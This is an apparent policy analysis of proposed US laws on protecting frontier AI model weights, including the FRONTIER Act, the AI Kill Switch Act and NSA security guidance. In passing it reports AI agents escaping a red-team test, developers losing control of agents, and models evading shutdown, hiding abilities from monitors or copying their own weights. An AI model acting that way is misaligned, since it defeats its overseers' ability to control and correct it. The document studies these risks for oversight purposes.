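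The approval rule seems likely to survive such a challenge, but it is less clear that a rule requiring protection against state hackers would. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to write either rule, so an official who preferred light regulation could meet the deadline with a list of headings and a sentence or two under each.

The text also has a gap, because section 4(a) does not explicitly require a framework to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, and the fines for framework violations apply only to breaches of section 4. The office of Trahan, the bill's sponsor, describes the frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but its summary is not legally binding. A judge might enforce the requirements anyway, because they would otherwise have no purpose. Congress could fix this by adding one line to section 4(a).

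The schedule is also tight for a rulemaking, and the new office would have to hire staff first. If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, the frameworks would still be due after a year, and developers would write the first ones without any minimum requirements.

### The licensed assessors

Very large developers would need an IVO in addition to the yearly auditor, to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate.

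To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will recommend fixes and check them, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so it could hire professional hackers to try to steal a model's weights.

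An IVO would lose its licence if it ignored its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a strong reason to write down every security flaw it finds.

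The IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has fourteen days to tell the IVO what steps it has taken or intends to take. Seven days later, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within thirty days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

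The bill would fine developers for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it or publish its findings, but it does not list refusing a recommendation as grounds for a fine. Suppose the IVO recommends cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 2,000 to 50, and the developer answers that it will cut the number to 1,500. The IVO can declare this inadequate. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may not apply to developers. The Under Secretary could order another assessment or add the limit of 50 to the minimum requirements for all developers. Otherwise, the developer would mainly face bad publicity, and it could redact the details on cybersecurity grounds.

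Assessors also create a security risk, because they may see everything and must keep unredacted reports for five years. The bill lets developers impose security rules on an IVO only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The matching clause for the yearly auditor also mentions cybersecurity and national security, so their omission from the IVO clause may be an oversight. Model weights are surely trade secrets, but a developer and an IVO might disagree about who may copy a diagram of the network that holds them.

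Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one able to take on a client. If the licensing rules were issued on time and the first licence followed immediately, the deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment. If no organisation qualified, there would be no deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry.

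### Weighing a model's benefits against theft

An IVO would judge safeguards by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk includes risk from poor storage, because the bill's definition covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use.

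For theft, the expected harm is roughly the chance of a theft, times the chance that the thief's use of the model leads to a catastrophe, times the damage. Suppose that a popular model will bring benefits worth $200 billion. There is a 10 percent chance that someone steals it and a 5 percent chance that a stolen copy leads to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The expected harm is then

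0.10 × 0.05 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion,

far below the benefits, so the model passes. It would pass even if theft were certain, since the expected harm would still be only $25 billion. Read literally, the benchmark would let the developer of a very valuable model leave its weights almost unguarded.

A duty of reasonable care differs because it requires weighing each precaution separately. If a $50 million security system would halve the chance of theft and so prevent $1.25 billion in expected harm, a careful developer would buy it. The federal benchmark compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so the developer could pass without the system. An IVO could still recommend the system, but could not easily call the developer's security unacceptable for lacking it.

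The benchmark is much stricter for models that the public never uses, which the IVO must also assess. For example, a version without safeguards that researchers keep for testing might have benefits of $500 million. If a stolen copy had a 20 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the developer would have to keep the chance of theft below half a percent. The benchmark would therefore be demanding for models like this one, which are among the worst to lose.

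It also leaves out one of the main reasons for protecting weights. As in the state laws, a catastrophe includes only mass casualties or enormous damage from certain things the model itself does. A foreign government might use stolen weights to catch up with American AI companies without causing such an incident, and the IVO would not count that loss in its calculation.

In practice, assessors would probably rely on something easier to check, such as RAND's security levels. An applicant for an IVO license must name its benchmarks, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments. The Under Secretary could therefore license only IVOs that expect, for example, SL4 for models able to help build a biological weapon. This would be a second way to set a protection standard, but it would apply only to the largest developers and would not require them to fix the problems an IVO found.

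### Incident reports and penalties

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report the theft imagined for March 2028, in which a foreign intelligence service copied weights and hurt nobody. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident begins with "[u]nauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, and this part of the definition requires no injury. A developer would also have to report an intruder who only opened the files.

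A frontier developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Both duties would apply to all frontier developers, including a start-up with no sales.

The bill would also require developers to report any "[l]oss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. It doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents dozens of times during testing, and each case, as described, would seem to require a federal report.

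A report only has to include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. Without such a regulation, a developer could report a theft without explaining how it happened. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena records or inspect a server room. It also doesn't require developers to look for intruders, so a developer that kept poor logs might never learn enough to have to file a report.

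The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that ignored its own framework for sixty days could owe up to $60 million. The US attorney general, and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could sue and ask for an injunction. The fines would also apply to small frontier developers, which face no penalties under the state laws. A developer would still not be in breach just because its model was stolen.

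A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day. Registration would resemble New York's disclosure statement, and a privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could make the restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", for example by forbidding a developer to run a model until it moved the weights to an isolated network. No other provision in the bill so clearly lets an official require a specific protection from an individual company.

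The power has tight limits:

- The Secretary must begin with a **provisional order**, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lapses after at most 45 days.
- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within thirty days of the request and bears the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order.
- A **final order** needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

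A single provisional order and a single final order could together last about 135 days. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section.

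The bill's wording fits model weights poorly. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions storage, but the emergency power mentions only development, deployment and internal use. A developer could argue that the Secretary has no authority to act against a finished model that sits unused on a badly guarded server. After a theft, an order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but it would not stop the thief from using the stolen copy.

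### What changed from the June draft

The June draft was much broader. It was 269 pages long, with titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill is 74 pages long and keeps mainly the frontier AI part. The table compares the July bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

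| | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Rules for frameworks | Secretary of Commerce may set them; power expires after three years | Under Secretary must set minimum requirements within 180 days; no expiry |
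| Compliance check | By an IVO, twice a year, for large developers | By an auditor, yearly, for large developers |
| Judgement of adequacy | By an IVO, twice a year, for large developers | By an IVO, at least twice a year, for very large developers only |
| Theft of weights without injury | Reportable within 15 days | Reportable within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
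| Government study of weight protection | Yes, by the GAO | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Money for the supervisor | $100 million a year for three years | None, apart from registration fees |

The clause on weights is worded the same in the June draft and the July bill. The July bill adds a deadline for deciding what a framework must contain, which leaves less for the developer to decide. But it limits the assessment of adequacy to the largest companies. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years and $20 billion in AI spending would have needed an IVO under the June draft if it earned more than $500 million in the latest year. Under the July bill, it would need only the yearly auditor.

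The dropped GAO study would have helped whoever had to write a security standard. Within a year, the GAO would have described the "physical, digital, and other security protocols" that protect the weights of highly capable models, judged whether they were sufficient, and recommended action to Congress. The draft gave the GAO no express right to see companies' records, so the study might have depended on their cooperation. It would still have been a public assessment from outside the industry, whereas current evidence on developers' security comes largely from leaks and the companies' own statements.

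The July bill also drops the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs and, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developed voluntary security standards. A separate Obernolte bill would write CAISI into law, and the House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

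### Objections and prospects

DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups objected to its limits on state laws, while Republicans said regulation could undermine innovation. One safety group thought the draft did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

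Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, answered in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he had backed the draft to develop a better bill, and that this had succeeded because of advice from researchers, experts and civil society. The changes partly support his claim. The shorter reporting deadline, emergency orders and compulsory minimum requirements all address the complaint that the draft was too weak. The limits on state laws are narrower, but they no longer expire after three years.

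Losing the whistleblower section is harder to defend, because outsiders rarely see when a developer neglects the security of its model weights. Members of the public, including employees, could still report an incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the bill would not stop an employer from dismissing an engineer who did so.

Another dispute is whether Congress should write security requirements into the law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves them out. He argues that licensed assessors, unlike detailed technical standards in a statute, can adapt as models and best practices change. That is a fair argument against putting, say, a limit of fifty people into a statute. It is weaker against an agency rule, which section 3(b) already provides for and which the Under Secretary would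 have to review every year.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. One of its staff argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that oversight now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom is promoting its own idea, but California's experience supports the point. The state learned of more than 50 undisclosed losses of control only by investigating OpenAI.

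The bill has not become law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, with no further step listed as of early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills in its title had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

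## Which federal body would supervise the developers' security?

No federal agency supervises how private AI developers protect their model weights. Since 2023, members of Congress have variously proposed giving authority over frontier developers to the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, a new licensing body, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary for AI Security to the Commerce Department. A Senate bill from December 2024 addressed theft most directly. It would have had federal agencies write security standards for weights and fine developers that didn't meet them.

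### Security standards for weights

Five U.S. senators, including Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. The bill would split supervision between the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce. CISA, the cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, would "develop or identify cybersecurity standards" for safeguarding model weights and other sensitive information, working with the NSA, NIST and the head of a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce. Developers would have to implement the standards and report to the new office, which could set up ways to check their reports. Developers that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million a day, whether or not a theft had occurred.

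The clause set CISA no deadline, although the bill gave the review office a year to write its own standards. The word "identify" would have let CISA adopt an existing general standard such as ISO 27001, which OpenAI already follows, instead of writing one for model weights. The bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". Once a company had launched one covered model, the standards could have applied to all its weights, but a company that trained a frontier model and kept it in-house could have argued that the act didn't apply to it.

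Poor security might not have stopped a release either. The office had up to 90 days to review a model before release and had to check compliance with the whole act, but it could prohibit the release only if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

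The senators introduced the bill fifteen days before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

### Licences and charters

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework proposing an independent oversight body, outside the existing departments, to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, developers would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit developers.

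The outline didn't mention protecting weights, although a regulator could have treated theft as one of the risks to manage. It dealt with foreign adversaries separately, by calling for export controls on advanced models. A developer with weak security would presumably have lost its licence, but the outline left such details to later legislation. The senators never introduced the licensing scheme as a bill.

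Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar idea in September 2026 in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. Companies could then build or sell such systems only with a charter from the department, Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in most other laws and bills.

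*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sanders's office, describes a department that would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". The department's rules would have to ensure "safe and secure development and deployment". With that mandate, it could require a certain level of weight security for a charter and look at internal models as well as released ones. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Existing weights would still need guarding during the pause, since a foreign rival that stole them would be free to keep developing them.

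*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Trump administration has backed the opposite approach. Forkast reported that two senior US officials co-hosted a meeting in early September where the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI.

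### Tests, incident reports and shutdown orders

Other bills would give an existing department a narrower job. Hawley and Blumenthal later replaced their licensing proposal with compulsory testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, now before the U.S. Congress, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for all models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No developer could deploy such a model without taking part. The department could demand the model's weights, code and training data, and a developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

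The bill doesn't require developers to keep their weights secure. The department would use its tests to develop "recommended containment protocols", and it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. *Review* (2025), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, argued that the duty to hand over information, enforced by a penalty, already amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. The tracker Legisletter, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no later action.

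Testing before release can't reveal a theft that happens later. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who wants to combine such tests with reports of adverse events. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a reporting system in June 2026. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have Commerce decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, and their developers would then have seven days to report certain incidents. These include:

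- unauthorized access to weights, or their theft;
- an attempted theft that the developer reasonably believes had a credible prospect of success;
- a model's own attempt to copy out weights without permission, outside a testing environment;
- a near miss that ended well only by luck, if it would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

Other developers can learn what to expect from failed attempts, but neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act clearly requires developers to report them. Moran's bill also requires more detail than the FRONTIER Act. A report must name the suspected attacker, the method and the safeguard that failed, if known. Commerce could subpoena records and witnesses to check compliance, and the penalty would be up to $2 million a day.

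The bill sets no security standard, though, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in a report "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer that sent it. This restriction is meant to encourage companies to describe their mistakes fully, without fear that the description will be used against them. If a report revealed that a developer lets 2,000 employees copy its weights, Commerce could use the report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security, which might include pressing the developer to fix the problem. But if Commerce ordered a fix, the developer would have a good argument that the order was a form of regulation that the bill forbids.

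Moran introduced the bill on June 25. He believes a separate reporting bill could move faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

A month later he joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give Homeland Security emergency powers, exercised through CISA. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or slow it down, and Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Companies would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, and up to $2 million for other violations.

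This power is triggered only by a covered incident, which is something the AI system itself does, such as evading a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Theft by a person doesn't count, so Homeland Security could give no order under this bill if the foreign service in the March 2028 example stole a model.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack on Hugging Face, which prompted several of the bill's supporters to speak up, began in such a test. Homeland Security would probably argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

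After an order, the developer must preserve the model's weights so that investigators can examine them, but the bill doesn't specify how securely the weights must be kept. The House received the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu was still calling for its passage on August 6 in a post from his office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

| Proposal | Supervisor | Power over weight security | Sanction | How far it got |
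|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Independent licensing body | Could treat security as part of risk management | Presumably loss of the licence | Outline only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Review office in Commerce, with CISA writing the standards | Developers must implement standards for safeguarding weights | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced; lapsed January 2025 |
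| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department | May demand weights for testing; no duty to secure them | At least $1 million a day; no deployment | Referred to a Senate committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | Commerce | Must receive reports of thefts and credible attempts | Up to $2 million a day | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security, through CISA | May order shutdowns, but not because people stole weights | Up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order | Introduced |
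| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | New Department of AI | Rules for "safe and secure" development | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced |

### What presidents have done without Congress

For about a year, the federal government required developers to explain how they protected their weights. In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. The requirement provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold most later bills adopted.

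Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about the industries that national defence depends on. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to keep factories supplying the military, not to regulate software. The reporting power let officials ask about a developer's security but not order improvements.

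The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun using this power. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reports weren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reporting requirement improved any developer's security.

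In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion framework, an export rule the Biden administration had issued that January. The rule would have restricted sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad.

In 2026 the Trump administration began to intervene more forcefully, but mainly over who could use new models. Around June, Commerce issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Lieu identified the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and said their hacking abilities led to the restrictions. The White House also restricted OpenAI models, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises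 alarms* (2026), a Politico story on Lieu's website. The restrictions worried foreign governments enough that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

These actions show that the executive branch can act quickly without a new statute. They do little to prevent theft, because an export licence requirement doesn't stop a spy from copying a model. Commerce might be able to require good security as a condition of a licence, which would give it some leverage over developers with foreign customers, but there is no public sign that it did so in June.

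The testing scheme that the White House set up the same month is voluntary, so a developer could refuse to let officials examine its servers. PYMNTS describes the scheme as an expansion of federal testing before public release, with several agencies working with developers on cybersecurity and national security evaluations. The government could use these evaluations to learn which models would be most dangerous if stolen.

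### How the supervisors compare

A supervisor of weight security needs staff who can judge how good a developer's defences are. The 2024 Senate bill had the most detailed plan for staffing. Its review office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and appointment, and eight agencies, including the NSA and CISA, would each have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill required expertise in cybersecurity as well as AI, and authorized $50 million.

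The Energy Department already has many of the people needed for this work. Biometric Update notes its experience in national security research and its supercomputers, which are among the most capable in the world. Its staff have also guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades. But Chemical Facility Security News points out that the Risk Evaluation Act gives the department no new money for the programme. CISA knows more than Commerce about defending ordinary networks, but it lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and the Kill Switch Act adds duties without funding them. Commerce's specialists at CAISI mostly test what models can do, which takes different skills from testing whether someone could break into a data centre.

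The new department that Sanders and Casar propose would start with no staff, and Stan reports that their bill would pause advanced AI until the department is fully staffed. Opponents in Congress could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, while developers would have a reason to lobby for its funding.

Access to classified threat information matters most for defence against states. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is recruiting engineers at a particular laboratory, or that it has found a flaw in a widely used chip. A supervisor without that knowledge would be basing its rules on past attacks. Energy and Homeland Security both have their own intelligence offices, and many Energy employees hold security clearances. The 2024 bill gave the NSA a part in writing the standards. Moran's bill lets Commerce pass incident reports to intelligence agencies,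 but doesn't provide for those agencies to send warnings back. A new independent licensing body would have had to negotiate all of these arrangements.

That body would have been more independent of the companies, since Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. The other designs would mostly rely on the ordinary ethics rules for federal employees. Independence would be especially difficult for Commerce, because its job includes promoting American business. Energy also has some ties to the leading developers, since its laboratories use their models in research.

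A strict independence rule that barred developers' recent employees would leave the supervisor short of experts, because most people who know how to protect frontier weights work for the few companies that own them. The special hiring powers in the 2024 bill seem a reasonable compromise if the office keeps former employees out of decisions about their old companies.

The bills divide among several agencies the powers to inspect and compel that a single supervisor would need. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could subpoena records, but only to enforce the duty to report. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could inspect a company's premises, but only to verify that the company had obeyed an order. The Energy Department could obtain almost any technical material but do little with it except test and advise. Under the 2024 bill, the review office could fine a developer for weak security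 and establish ways of verifying compliance, but it had no express power to subpoena records or enter a building.

The 2024 design still looks the strongest for protecting model weights. It assigned the standard to agencies that study attackers and enforcement to an office with money and specialist staff. Congress could repair its main weakness by adding Moran's subpoena power without his limits on how officials use what they learn. This combination would make incident reports somewhat less candid, so Congress might be wise to keep those limits for the reports and let inspectors gather their own evidence.

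### A supervisor as a target for thieves

If a supervisor holds copies of developers' weights, thieves could steal them from the supervisor as well as from the developers. This problem is most serious under the Risk Evaluation Act, because it lets the Energy Department ask for the weights themselves.

Suppose that a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing a model's weights to a thief in a given year. The department guards its copy better, so its chance is only 5 percent. These figures are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance that someone steals the model from at least one of the two places is

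1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent.

An extra copy of a model adds risk even if its holder is half as likely as the developer to have it stolen. If the developer's risk of theft is 10 percent and the department's is 5 percent, the programme would have to cut the developer's risk to about 5.3 percent to keep the total at 10 percent. The bill doesn't require developers to improve their security. A thief who broke into the department might also get several companies' models at once.

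Government agencies are not especially safe places to keep secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The department reported that the attack affected only a small number of systems, and there was no sign that the intruders had reached classified information. That case is partly reassuring because the department keeps its most sensitive material on separate classified networks. The Risk Evaluation Act calls for classified testing, which suggests that its sponsors had such networks in mind, but it does not specify how the department must store the weights it receives.

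Ordinary federal information security rules would apply, and officials who leaked a company's trade secrets could face prosecution. But a developer that considered the department's storage less secure than its own would have no express right to refuse for that reason, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it refused.

The department has a legitimate reason to want the weights. Testers who work only through a website see the model with its safeguards on. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, they may need to retrain the model and remove its refusals, which requires deeper access. They could do this without taking the weights away, by working on the developer's premises under its security controls, much as Illinois allows developers to require of their auditors. The bill leaves some room for this approach because a developer has to provide only what is "necessary to carry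 out the program". A developer could argue that a second copy isn't necessary if the department can run every test on site. Adding a sentence to the bill would settle whether on-site access is enough.

Security plans and incident reports are less valuable to a thief than model weights, since a thief who has read them must still steal the weights. But a document of a few pages is much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights, and its theft may go unnoticed. The reports under Moran's bill would be especially useful to an attacker because they would describe which safeguard failed and how, perhaps before the developer had repaired it, and Commerce would hold them for every covered company. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to establish procedures for protecting the reports and exempts them from public-records requests. The 2024 bill likewise ordered its review office to work out how to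 protect sensitive submissions.

A supervisor can further reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive plans at the developer's office and keeping only its conclusions. A breach of the supervisor would then expose less, but the supervisor would also have less evidence on file to prove a violation in court. It would lose little evidence by not keeping model weights, because an inspector would use access records to show that too many people can copy them.

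## What has Congress asked defence and intelligence agencies to do?

Congress has told the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states, and the Defense Department to set security requirements for the companies that supply it with AI. Both instructions are in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Nobody is required to follow the NSA's guidance, and only the Defense Department's suppliers will have to meet its requirements.

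The NSA is well placed to help defend against state hackers because it knows how such attacks work, both from breaking into foreign networks and from defending the US government's most sensitive ones. But it has no authority to regulate private companies, and none of the texts below would give it any.

### The playbook bill

The most ambitious plan for the NSA is H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would have the agency write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending advanced AI from theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025 with one other Republican and two Democrats.

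Under the bill, the NSA's director would decide which AI has capabilities that "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". The examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in hacking, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction or AI self-improvement. The bill has no computing threshold, so a cheaply trained model could qualify. This avoids Governor Newsom's objection to the cost and computing thresholds in SB 1047.

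The bill also defines theft much more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition covers architectures and "core algorithmic insights" as well as weights, and includes theft by any means, including "exploitation of public interfaces", a phrase that fits distillation. Including insights makes the job harder but more useful. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple effective computing power every year, so a thief who learned the techniques could skip years of work without copying any weights.

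In the playbook, the NSA would identify weak points in data centres and at developers, list the components and information that would most help a thief, and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. It would also have to say whether any levels of security would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.

RAND had already judged in 2024 that developers would need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5, its highest security level. A company can't grant security clearances or find out which of its job applicants work for a foreign intelligence service. The bill would require the NSA to decide whether companies need such help, though the words "if any" allow it to decide that they don't.

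The NSA would then have to explain how the government would get involved. The explanation must include "a hypothetical initiative" to build advanced AI "in a highly secure governmental environment", covering at least:

- cybersecurity and the protection of weights;
- staff vetting, security clearances and control of access;
- counterintelligence, meaning measures against foreign spies;
- plans for emergencies.

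H.R. 3919 would not start such a project, but a description from the NSA would give Congress a better idea of what one would involve. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a government programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

A separate clause provides that nothing in the paragraph on security levels "shall be construed to authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". Legally, the clause changes little, because the rest of the bill gives the NSA no power over companies either. It probably matters more as reassurance to developers, who could tell the NSA about their weaknesses knowing that this bill would not turn the NSA's findings into an order. Congress could still use those findings later to write a binding law.

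Reassuring developers would be important because the NSA would depend on their goodwill. The bill requires the NSA to review their safety policies, interview experts and visit facilities where companies develop AI, but doesn't require anyone to let it in. The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from nation-states. RAND fits that description well and runs several federally funded centres.

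The NSA would have to give the congressional intelligence committees a progress report 90 days after enactment and a final report after 270 days. The final report would need a public version, with the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

The bill has not become law. The House referred it to the Intelligence Committee on the day LaHood introduced it, and Congress.wiki (2025) showed no further step five months later.

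### The narrower version that became law

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 on its own initiative. The following May, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have written the centre into law. The bill dealt with attacks on AI systems in general, not specifically with weights. The centre would have developed guidance on countering attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and offered researchers a "test-bed" for studying AI security. Other parts of the bill would have added AI flaws to the government's vulnerability databases and created a public record of incidents that companies reported voluntarily.

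The Secure AI Act lapsed, but Congress still gave the centre a legal basis in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 (Kraus, 2026). As a result, an NSA director can't quietly close the centre, and Congress can give it further tasks.

Congress did so a year later. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes an intelligence authorization act, and Section 6601 adds to the centre's duties by requiring the NSA to develop "security guidance to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), overlaps with the less controversial parts of the playbook bill and does not mention model weights by name.

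| | H.R. 3919, as introduced | Section 6601, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States only |
| Threats | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Levels of security that need government involvement | NSA must identify any | Not mentioned |
| Hypothetical government project | NSA must describe one | Not mentioned |
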